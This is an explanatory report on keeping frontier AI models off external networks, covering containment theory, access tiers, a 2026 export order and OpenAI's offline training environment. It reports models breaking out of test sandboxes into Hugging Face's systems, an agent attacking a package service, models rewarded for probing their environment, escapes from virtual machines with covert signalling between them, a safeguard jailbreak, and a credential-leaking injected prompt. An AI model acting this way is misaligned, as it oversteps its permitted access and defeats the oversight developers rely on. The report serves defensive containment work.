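# Keeping frontier AI models off external networks: what hard containment requires and where it is argued to fail

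## What hard containment is and where the idea comes from

In AI safety, containment means limiting which computers, networks and data an AI system can reach. It matters because frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now run code, install software and browse the web, so they may reach systems nobody meant them to reach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which models under test got past the controls around them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

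Hard containment is the strict form of containment, which uses technical and physical barriers to keep a model off outside networks even if it tries to reach them. The phrase has no settled use in the research literature. The nearest established term is "heavy containment", which dates from 2016. As its authors redefined it a year later, it sets a more demanding standard than hard containment. The idea is closer to the "hard boundary" on an agent's reach in *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 engineering post by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

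The word "containment" on its own is used even more loosely. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) counts limits on the speed of an AI's self-improvement as containment, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses the word for the protection of Amazon's computing hardware and development accounts. In this report, it means only limits on what the model itself can contact or affect. Who may send requests to the model is a separate matter, on which a company can have a quite different policy.

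### The parts of the system

A language model is stored as a file of learned numbers, called weights. Large models have billions of weights or more, according to *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2024). Anyone with a copy of the file and enough hardware can run the model. Running a model is called inference. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

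Training sets the model's weights. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from web pages, books and code. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. This stage complicates containment because the model has to act in order to learn. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that a model learning to program must run programs repeatedly, possibly before it has finished its safety training.

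An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools. Brooker (2026), in a blog post on agent safety, repeats the definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" and adds that inference is only one tool in the larger system. The model's weights usually sit on one set of machines, while the commands it writes run on another. When an agent reaches the internet, a program acting on the model's output opens the connection. Containing a model therefore largely means containing the machines that carry out its output.

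Suppose a coding agent needs a software library that it does not have. Its request travels outward along a chain:

model server → agent loop → sandbox → host → package service → internet

1. The model server runs inference. The result is a line of text, in this case a command to install the library.
2. The agent loop, an ordinary program, reads the text and passes the command to a sandbox, a restricted computing environment for code that nobody has reason to trust.
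3. The sandbox runs the command. It may be a container, which gives a program its own view of files and network but usually shares the core of the operating system (the kernel) with its neighbours. Or it may be a virtual machine, a simulated computer with a kernel of its own.
4. The host is the real computer underneath. Its settings, and those of the network around it, determine which connections the sandbox may open. Suppose they allow exactly one, to the package service.
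5. The package service is a kind of proxy, an intermediary that makes requests on behalf of other machines. If it holds a copy of the library, it hands that over. If not, it fetches one from the public internet.

An air gap removes the last network link, between the package service and the outside, so staff must bring in copies of whatever the agents will need.

OpenAI's research sandboxes had roughly this layout in the first half of 2026. OpenAI describes them as isolated virtual computers in the cloud, with internet access switched off for some tasks and an internally hosted package service for installing software. The sandbox in the example has no internet access, but the chain still ends at the internet. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) argues that sandboxing works only if every relevant effect of the program passes through something that checks it, so the package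 service is part of the boundary whether or not anyone designed it to be.

Companies choose where to draw the boundary, and they revise that choice. For Claude Cowork, a desktop product for office work, Anthropic first ran the whole agent loop inside a virtual machine. Any fault during start-up made the product unusable, so the engineers moved the loop outside and left only code execution inside. They judged the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still limits which files and connections are available to that code.

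A sandbox contributes to containment only if it isolates running code, but the word "sandbox" has other meanings. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) explains that writers on AI agents also use it for environments that a language model imitates, with no real machine behind them. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) uses it for any bounded and instrumented setting for tests, including supervised real-world trials.

### Alignment, monitoring and weight security

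Containment is a security measure, but it is easy to confuse with developers' other safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) distinguishes monitoring, which detects concerning behaviour, from alignment, which makes harmful actions less likely, and security measures, which limit what a system can access or affect.

Alignment training can make a model very unlikely to try to misbehave, but it doesn't limit what the model can access. Anthropic reports an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a harmful prompt that looked like routine work. In 24 of 25 runs of that prompt, Claude sent the employee's credentials to an outside address. This isn't a general failure rate, because every run used the same prompt, which had already worked once. The reason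 for the failure does generalise, because the instruction came from the user and so an automated filter checking for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to flag. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network and file access would have stopped the attack.

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) take this independence from alignment to its limit. They treat the model as an oracle that might output any action, and prove that a software layer around it enforces a stated policy for every possible output. The proof therefore does not depend on the model's character. However, the guarantee covers only the events included in their formal model of the boundary, so it does not cover any path to the outside that the formal model omits.

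Monitoring means watching what the model does, and it can miss things. When people had to approve Claude Code's actions one at a time, they approved about 93% of the requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention the more requests they saw. The automated system that replaced these approvals catches roughly 83% of overeager actions before they run. A barrier doesn't depend on human attention, but it can interfere with monitoring. Corporate customers found that the virtual machine around Claude Cowork also shut out the security software they use to monitor their own computers.

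Containment is distinct from weight security, which stops outsiders from stealing the model. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for AI developers, treats the two aims separately. It calls for an air-gapped network containing "weight enclaves", closed areas that hold the weights. Experiments that AI models conduct run in confined environments outside the enclaves, so a model's commands execute separately from its own weights. A developer could guard its weights well while giving its agents access to the open web, or the reverse. The two aims overlap in one case, when a model tries to send out a copy of itself.

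### From confined programs to contained AI

The underlying problem is older than modern AI. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs a program that somebody else wrote. The program needs the customer's data to do its job, and the customer needs a way to be sure that it will not pass the data to the program's owner. If the program computes wrong answers, the customer at least has those answers as evidence, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

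To confine a program, it is enough to forbid it from calling any other program. Lampson called this rule "total isolation" but dismissed it as "quite impractical", since even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can carry information out. He replaced it with a rule of transitivity, under which a confined program may call a second program only if the second is trustworthy or also confined. The package service in the example above is such a second program.

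Trustworthy programs are hard to write because information can escape by many routes. Lampson sorted these routes into three kinds. Storage channels are files and similar places that the confined program can write to and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels, such as the bill for the service, exist to carry something out. Covert channels, such as the load that a program puts on a shared machine, were never meant to carry information. To block leaks through legitimate and covert channels, the customer must be able to dictate everything that goes into them, and the operating system must enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down. Lampson conceded that enforcement might take a great deal of resources and that capping the rate of leakage would take fewer. He also doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

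Lampson's program could do only one kind of harm, leaking data to its owner. An AI agent with outside access can also act on the systems it finds. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) restated the problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks. It defined containment as preventing such a system from tampering with its environment without authorisation, while keeping the observations made during tests reliable.

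The second half of that definition comes from a problem with testing. Developers don't know how capable a system is until they test it, but the test itself is dangerous if the system is capable enough. Babcock and colleagues give the example of a system whose only goal is a high score in *Super Mario Brothers*. It explores the game and finds a bug that lets it set the score directly. Still seeking only a higher score, it then looks for flaws in the software that runs the game, because larger numbers might be possible outside it, and ends up executing code on a server.

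Their container must therefore do more than block the network. It should:

- close every unintended channel in or out;
- keep logs truthful;
- run checks that the system cannot remove;
- make each run repeatable;
- restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards;
- stop parallel tests from communicating with one another.

An air gap helps with the first item and does little for the rest. They note that it is also harder to maintain than it sounds, because developers may create unintended connections while working around technical problems.

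Security researchers already used sandboxes to study malware, but the 2016 paper says that the requirements for containing AI differ significantly, without itemising the differences. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) explains more fully why existing tools fell short. Advanced AI would need many connected machines with containment enforced on each, and the available sandboxes were not designed for that. It would also need graphics processors (GPUs), whose complicated drivers require the low-level hardware access that a sandbox is meant to block. Emulating a processor instruction by instruction, a common technique in malware analysis, slows computation heavily. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy also searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major product they looked at had had a critical vulnerability within the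 previous two years. Such flaws are a considerably bigger problem with a program that might discover the next one by itself than with ordinary malware.

The same paper adopts a grading of containment from the 2016 paper, which sorted mechanisms only by their cost to developers, and adds a security requirement to the top grade. Light containment is cheap and convenient, and includes virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes. Medium containment adds modest costs, such as specialised hardware. Heavy containment gives strong theoretical grounds for confidence even against a superintelligence, for example by restricting all output to a few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order. By this scale, much of the containment in everyday use in 2026 is light. Hard containment, as the term is used here, does not correspond to any one grade. It requires a barrier that does not depend on the model's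 cooperation, but does not guarantee that the barrier would hold against every conceivable intelligence.

One 2017 proposal, from Babcock and colleagues, was to keep a contained system ignorant of psychology, cybersecurity and the manuals for its own software. They thought this was feasible because researchers control everything the system learns from. The proposal fits frontier models poorly, because they learn from enormous collections of web pages, books and code, and much of that knowledge is already in their weights before anyone tests them.

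The authors saw containment as a temporary way to test and develop systems until researchers could build in sturdier safety properties. They acknowledged arguments, some based on role-played escapes, that no containment would hold a sufficiently intelligent system. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) calls their work foundational.

AI companies began working on containment in earnest in 2026. Anthropic published its account of containment in May. After the July breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and in August it was still holding back its largest planned run. In October it said it would no longer let frontier models access the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published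 in November, sets safeguards for each stage: sandboxed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use a model inside the company, and protections against misuse and misalignment at scale once outsiders can use it.

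## Choosing whose access to cut: the public, other outsiders, staff and the model itself

Isolating a frontier model involves separate decisions about inbound access and outbound reach. Inbound access is who may send requests to the model, whether the public, chosen outsiders or staff. Outbound reach is which networks and systems the model can contact or affect. Hard containment is about outbound reach, but when Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government restricted frontier models in the first half of 2026, they mostly limited inbound access.

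A developer can cut off the public's access to a model without cutting off the model's access to the network, or the reverse. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in tests, not answering customers. A public chatbot without tools may have millions of users, but it can't open a network connection because it only produces text on their screens. That text is still a way out, a legitimate channel in Lampson's terms, since a user can copy a command from the chat and run it.

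Customers who connect through an application programming interface (API) don't need to copy anything, because their software sends requests to the model and acts on the replies automatically. The developer then runs only the first link in the chain described earlier, from model server to internet. The customer controls the agent loop, the sandbox and the network rules, so the developer has no barrier there, even if its own research environment is perfectly sealed. The developer's main way to limit what the model can reach from a customer's machines is to control the customer's access to the model, by attaching conditions to the account, filtering requests and replies, or turning the customer away.

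### The levels of inbound access

Inbound access ranges from publishing the model to confining it to a few named employees.

| Level | Who holds what | Outbound paths that remain | What the restriction protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone can hold a copy of the weights | Whatever each holder's machines allow | Nothing, once the file is out |
| Public access | The developer holds the weights; anyone who signs up or pays can send requests | Tools that the developer supplies, and customers' own agents | Removal of safeguards by retraining; repeat misuse, since the developer can close accounts |
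| Vetted customers | The developer holds the weights; approved people and organisations send requests, often with fewer safeguards | The same paths, on approved customers' machines | Misuse by strangers |
| Evaluators and governments | The developer usually holds the weights; testers send requests and may inspect or alter parts of the model | The test environment and whatever it connects to | Wide use of a model before outsiders have tested it |
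| Internal deployment | The company holds everything; staff and internal agents use the model | Company code and servers, and the internet if the company permits it | Misuse by outsiders |
| Sealed group | A few named staff use the model in a closed environment | What those staff carry out, plus any network link | Misuse and leaks by other staff as well |

A developer that releases a model's weights openly loses control of it, because anyone who downloads the file can connect the model to any tool and retrain it to drop its safeguards. Sharing weights with a select group carries much of the same risk. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model then appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) blame the leak on human errors,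 technical errors and inadequate protections.

Withdrawing a model from outsiders doesn't necessarily limit what it can connect to. Staff may still use it as a coding agent, with access to internal code and servers that no customer would get. Restricting a model to internal use protects against misuse by outsiders, though critics object to the secrecy. Protecting against the model itself requires other measures, such as the alignment tests and monitoring in OpenAI's November policy.

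Limiting a model to a closed group of users is hard containment only if the model's environment also has no route to outside networks. A model that can browse the web has very wide outbound reach even if only ten researchers can use it.

### Structured access

The middle levels of the table grew out of structured access, in which the developer gives users a controlled interaction with the model. Shevlane (2022) named the practice in *Structured Access*, but it had already begun with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered to approved users through a web page and an API instead of publishing it. The developer uses the controls to prevent harmful use, whether or not the user intends harm, and to stop users from getting round the limits by altering or rebuilding the system.

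Use controls serve the first aim. They govern who may use the model, for what purpose, and with which capabilities. A developer can build them into the model or into the procedure for getting access. In Shevlane's example, a developer that doesn't want its language model to give medical diagnoses could strip medical text from the training data, or vet users and refuse anyone who plans to use the model for diagnosis.

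Modification and reproduction controls serve the second aim by protecting the use controls. The developer keeps the weights and training code private and defends its servers against theft. It can still let customers adjust the model in ways it has authorised, without giving them the weights.

The argument for this arrangement is that a model is both information and a tool. Its weights are a file that can be copied and passed on, and the same file does useful work when run on the right computer. A developer can therefore let people use the model without giving them the weights.

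Shevlane argues that publishing only part of the information works badly, because no amount of it enables only the good uses. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, so users could either generate nothing or find substitute code online and use the model fully. A developer also can't take information back after learning that it was dangerous, or stop recipients from passing it on. The LLaMA leak, a year after Shevlane made this argument, showed both problems.

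One objection is that structured access concentrates power in the companies that run the models. Shevlane answers that developers could let others make decisions about access, or governments could regulate the developers. Structured access is also limited as a means of containment because both sets of controls act on the user. A service that applies them perfectly could still give its model a web browser.

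### Vetted access in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. It gave the model to a small group of partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing, to find and fix flaws in software. In the announcement, which Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic said the model had uncovered serious flaws by the thousand, and that none of the major operating systems or browsers was free of them. Anthropic also predicted that such capabilities would soon spread, so the restriction was meant to give defenders a head start. The programme began with nearly 50 partners, and Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

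The next release, on 9 June, comprised Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The public got Fable 5, whose strong safeguards include classifiers (smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests), while Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. The current 5.2 versions follow the same pattern, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists separate verification programmes for security teams and life scientists. Public and vetted access are therefore separated partly by software, and a member of the public who defeats Fable's classifiers gains some of what a vetted partner has.

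OpenAI relied more on checking users. In February it launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside what it called its most cyber-capable reasoning model to date (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). By April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams if they passed verification, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

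OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels as they stood in May. Suppose a user asks for code that demonstrates a published vulnerability:

- GPT-5.5 with its default safeguards refuses, and may offer a harmless alternative such as a version scanner.
- GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access writes the code for a verified defender, but declines to run it against a live target.
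- GPT-5.5-Cyber, in preview for specialised work such as authorised penetration testing, will carry out the live test.

OpenAI trained the Cyber version of GPT-5.5 mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more capable than the ordinary version. Among these versions, those open to fewer people will do more to systems outside their own sandbox. Vetting users helps defend against bad users but does not contain the model.

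Vetting also depends on the approved person being the one who uses the account, so OpenAI requires phishing-resistant account security for its most permissive models. In June, OpenAI also began letting approved security vendors use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access in products for their own customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). OpenAI vets the vendors, but their customers also benefit from the model.

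Governments mostly get access for testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has voluntary testing agreements with frontier developers, and Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to set up another voluntary scheme, under which companies could show the government powerful models up to 30 days before wider release, as Fortune (2026) reported. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, objects that the threshold for including models in the scheme is classified, so outsiders can't examine the criteria.

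Testing a model before release gives another party access to it. Later that month, the US government also tried to keep others out by asking OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) describes this as the first such request before a launch. OpenAI complied with a limited preview, which it presented as a step towards general release. The White House cleared the wider launch in July, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026).

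### What outside evaluators may touch

A thorough evaluation can require access to the model's internals, which is also useful to a thief. Hurel and colleagues, who wrote their report for RUSI with Google's support, consulted 39 experts about this trade-off. They distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator sends requests and sees the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or permission to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen data). White-box access covers everything, including the weights and the training data.

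Their Access–Risk Matrix sets eight types of access against eight security risks. A "high" rating means that the access is a primary mechanism for the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that the access helps meaningfully, and "low" that it contributes little or indirectly. These are the ratings for five types of access and four of the risks:

| Type of access | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Access that outlasts its authorisation |
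|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending requests | Medium | Not applicable | High | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | Not applicable |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | High |
| Tools and environment | Not applicable | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | High |

Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change the model's internals as the most dangerous type of access overall, because an evaluator who has it could install hidden behaviour that affects every later user. Even black-box access carries some risk of theft through distillation, which means training a new model on the old one's answers. They recommend credentials that expire automatically, logs of each session and closed environments from which evaluators can't export the weights. They call their ratings indicative and base them on published research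 and incidents as well as expert opinion.

The matrix has a gap for containment because it concentrates on what people might do, by malice or mistake, and sets aside misbehaviour by the model. Its row for tools and environment covers code execution and network access, which determine what a model can reach outside its environment, but the only risks rated there are bypassed safeguards and lingering access. No column covers a model that uses the network on its own initiative during the evaluation, as happened in OpenAI's tests two months after the matrix came out. The matrix also leaves out open models and testing by governments.

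### The order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government tried to restrict two models by the nationality of their users. On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter under export-control law. The letter required a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model within the country, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which drew on a copy of the letter.

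The requirement extended to "deemed exports". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export occurs when a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. Foreign persons include people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents, and organisations incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic therefore had to cut off foreign nationals everywhere, including its own employees.

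The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers as a result. Anthropic later explained that this was because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Its other models stayed available.

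The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic responded that weaker public models could find the same flaws and every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports the administration's position that the company had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns.

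Anthropic's evidence about the technique in the report is good, but it doesn't settle the wider worry that a jailbreak (a way of bypassing safeguards) could unlock a broad range of abilities. The company itself expected somebody to find one eventually. Since Fable and Mythos are one model, such a jailbreak would give any member of the public roughly what Anthropic reserves for vetted partners. The worry remained even though US and British officials had taken part in thousands of hours of attempts to break Fable's safeguards before its launch.

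Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. In a second letter on 26 June, he dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 stayed restricted. On 30 June he withdrew the controls entirely, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

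By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier for the public version. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had also promised to give designated government partners expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. The dispute had begun over a rule about who could use the models, but Anthropic mentions no nationality check in its account of the settlement.

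A restriction by category works only if the developer can tell who belongs to the category. Anthropic couldn't determine nationality at short notice, so an order aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans. Anthropic could work from a list of named organisations, and it began restoring their access as soon as the second letter came. The list also covered the organisations' foreign employees, so the government no longer used nationality as the test for them.

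Sorting users by nationality would have been hard even with more time. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advice to companies from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that a foreign employee may use a model indirectly, through an office tool or an agent that passes requests to it. The developer would see a request from the customer's software and might know nothing about the person behind it. To enforce a nationality rule, every customer would have to check its own staff and trace each tool that calls the model.

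The order also did not limit which systems the model could reach. Without the general shutdown, an American customer who needed no licence to use Fable could have kept connecting it to any system. RUSI's commentary adds that sudden cut-offs may push other countries towards open-weight models. If that happens, restricting one company's model would move some users to models that no developer can contain.

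It remains unclear whether the government had the power to issue the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. This resembles Shevlane's distinction between lending a tool and giving away information. Fable's users never see its weights. The government could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers alone, though the Harvard essay questions whether the mere possibility of copying amounts to a release. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, challenged the order in court but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). That suit therefore produced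 no ruling on whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as exporting the model.

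## Building an environment without the internet

To limit what a model can reach, a developer has to rebuild the machines that carry out its commands, since access programmes and export orders limit who can use the model. OpenAI did this rebuilding in stages between July and October 2026.

Before the Hugging Face breach, the research sandboxes relied on the package service described earlier. OpenAI's technical report on the breach says some workloads (training or test jobs) could also use a second shared service, WebCache, which retrieved web content under central controls. OpenAI regarded this as a balance between security and usefulness, given its understanding of the threat at the time.

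After the breach, OpenAI stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters (groups of linked machines) wherever they could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet. It soon restored a narrower route for running code, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. In August it published the resulting security requirements, the strictest of which apply to cybersecurity workloads and to Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI had said on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra's cyber capabilities were "critical", the highest level in its risk framework.

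OpenAI's October account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, describes a new offline environment used in place of the live web. It covers training and evaluation inside the company, not the products customers use.

### Isolating each workload

A container alone is a weak barrier because it usually shares its kernel with the host. OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run inside virtual machines. On Linux, it puts a restricted container inside a small virtual machine, according to *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu.

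Suppose an agent writes a program and runs it in a container inside a virtual machine. The container limits which files and other programs it can access, so a task that involves one folder gets access only to that folder. When the program needs to open a file or use more memory, the virtual machine's own kernel handles the request. A hypervisor, the software that creates and runs virtual machines, separates that kernel from the real server's operating system. A program that breaks out of the container therefore controls only the virtual machine, unless it also exploits a flaw in the hypervisor.

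Each task also has its own permissions for tools, files and services. Agents that OpenAI wants to cooperate can share specified resources, while the design keeps everything else separate.

The August requirements cover software that handles a model's output as well as code the model writes. For example, a grading program may have to open a file the agent produced, and a malicious file could exploit a flaw in the program. If the grader runs outside any sandbox, that exploit would affect a machine the agent's sandbox was supposed to protect.

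Virtual machines on one server still share its hardware. OpenAI tested the October design by having its own models attack it. In *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*, Constantin (2026) reports that some models escaped their virtual machines and others passed signals between separate ones. A design that relied only on the sandbox would have failed this test.

### Isolating the network and the services that workloads share

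The workloads involved in the July breach had no direct connection to the internet, but they could still reach shared services, cloud systems and private network links. OpenAI concluded that any of these might provide an indirect way out. Lampson's rule of transitivity addressed the same problem.

OpenAI therefore began restricting outbound traffic across its research clusters. Connections can go only to a tightly controlled set of approved destinations, and high-risk workloads are barred from reaching the internet, even through an intermediary. Independent controls apply at the sandbox and cluster levels.

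In a cloud data centre, network boundaries are largely software settings, so a program with the right permissions could open a route for itself. OpenAI added controls to stop workloads from changing their own boundaries. The same controls apply to supporting services, in case an agent takes one over.

A shared service is a risk because an agent that takes it over gains its connections and permissions, and because it may let agents in separate workloads leave information for one another. Before July, many workloads logged in to the package service with the same credential. OpenAI removed that credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, after agents had misused the service. The breach began two days later through another flaw in the same service. By August, OpenAI had also removed potentially vulnerable shared services from the environment.

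It had also reduced standing privileges, the permissions an account holds all the time, whether or not its current task needs them. An intruder who takes over an account gets all of its standing privileges. For instance, a program that records measurements doesn't need to read other programs' files, so its account shouldn't be able to.

OpenAI's aim is that no single failure should open a path out. The layers are supposed to work as follows:

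- An agent that breaks out of its container is still inside a virtual machine.
- An agent that breaks out of the virtual machine is on a real server, but firewalls limit that server's connections and access rules limit which cloud services it can use.
- An agent that takes over a supporting service gains only what that service can reach, which should be very little.

Layered containment depends on the layers failing independently. If two barriers each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the failures are unrelated, both fail 1 time in 10,000. If both rely on the same password, a single leak opens both. Even the 1 in 10,000 figure is too optimistic, because agents can search for flaws and share what they find. OpenAI's technical report advises defenders to assume that models may discover new vulnerabilities and attack the controls.

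### Replacing the live web

Cutting the internet connection creates a problem for training because models need to practise finding information, operating websites and using software. 程 (2026), in *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型*, points out that if OpenAI dropped these tasks, training would no longer resemble the work the models do later.

OpenAI saved a large amount of web content in advance and built a search index for it. An agent searches the index and opens stored copies of pages. The pages can come from the real web, but their links lead only to other stored pages. According to Huxiu, all of OpenAI's reinforcement learning for frontier models now uses this offline environment. Agents can still use a browser, run code and operate a computer within the limits of each task.

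An agent can practise research on saved web pages, but to practise buying something it needs a site with working software behind the "buy" button. Developers use imitation websites for this. WebArena, an independent research project, provides a shop, a discussion forum, a content-management system and a software development platform, all of which run on the tester's own machines. It grades agents by results, for example by comparing an agent's answer about an order with the shop's records, or by checking that a code repository the agent was asked to create exists on the site.

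SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* counts more than 35 companies selling training environments. Some of these companies hire developers to copy the interfaces of services like DoorDash and Uber Eats. OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies to develop ChatGPT Agent, its product for carrying out tasks on the web.

An offline environment also makes tests easier to repeat, because stored pages stay the same until staff replace them. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues listed repeatable runs among their requirements for a container. But agents in an offline environment get no practice with current news or with sites that change while they are using them.

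More seriously, missing pages can lead an agent to try to get around its containment. In May 2026 OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible, because it depended on online documents and the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to break into the package service to reach the documents, but failed. OpenAI later found that the models behind the July breach had increasingly learned during training to probe their environment, particularly when expected tools or internet access were missing or broken. Probing sometimes helped them solve a task, so training rewarded it. Anyone who builds an offline environment therefore needs to find and remove tasks that depend on material outside it.

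OpenAI restricted live internet access in stages. Its plan after the July breach confined high-risk workloads to a cached service but let other research workloads fetch live pages with staff approval. On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet again through a misconfigured server. A month later, OpenAI ended live access in all frontier training. Constantin reports that the rule will stay until OpenAI has better safeguards. Anthropic had already cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations on 9 October.

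### Why a cluster is harder to isolate than one computer

The owner of a single computer can isolate it by unplugging the network cable and removing the wireless hardware. The computer keeps working because its storage, programs and user accounts are all inside it. A training cluster spreads those functions over many machines, which must communicate to work. During reinforcement learning, some machines run the model, others run the sandboxes, and others calculate new weights and send them to the machines running the model.

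Possible connections grow much faster than the number of machines. Ten machines can form 45 pairs, while 5,000 can form about 12.5 million. Network rules block most of those pairs, but forbidding direct links to the internet isn't enough. If a sandbox can reach a storage server, which can reach a login service, which can reach the internet, there may be a route out even though each link has a legitimate purpose.

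Agents can also move between machines. *From fork() to Fleet* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a talk by an OpenAI engineer, lists what an agent needs to run code: a safe place to execute it, durable storage for its work, and a scheduler that can restore the work wherever there is spare capacity. Because an agent may resume on a different machine from the one where it stopped, the storage and the scheduler have to connect to every machine it might use, and the same restrictions have to apply on all of them.

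The risk of a mistake also grows with the number of machines. If each machine has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a wrong network setting, and errors are independent, a cluster of 5,000 has about a 39% chance of at least one error. Engineers can reduce one-off errors by copying settings from a common template, but any mistake in the template then appears on every machine. A correct configuration can also become wrong over time. OpenAI warns that gaps often result from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks.

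Some readers of the October account asked why OpenAI didn't disconnect the cluster from outside networks. According to Huxiu, the company says the cluster still needs outside connections to collect performance metrics, record logs and check identities. Metrics help engineers notice failing machines before they spoil a run. Logs show what the agents did, and identity checks determine which people and programs may use the system. Logs and identity checks help with oversight, so cutting them off would make the environment more isolated but harder to monitor.

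This is a good reason not to disconnect the existing cluster overnight, but it doesn't show that training behind an air gap is impossible, because a developer could move all three functions, and the staff who depend on them, inside the sealed area. OpenAI says only that full isolation isn't possible yet.

### Three grades of isolation

Isolation from the internet comes in roughly three grades. Each permits different work and requires the developer to trust different things.

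| Grade | Work it permits | What the developer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered internet | Research on current pages, use of live services, installation of new software | The filter, every approved site, and the services that make requests for the agent |
| Offline with a few service links | Large-scale training on stored pages and imitation sites, tests on fixed material, remote monitoring | The sandbox and firewalls, the services at the end of each link, and whoever loads the stored material |
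| Full air gap | Use of a finished model on site, tests on fixed material, and training if every supporting service is inside | Staff and the storage devices they carry, hardware suppliers, and the separation between systems inside the gap |

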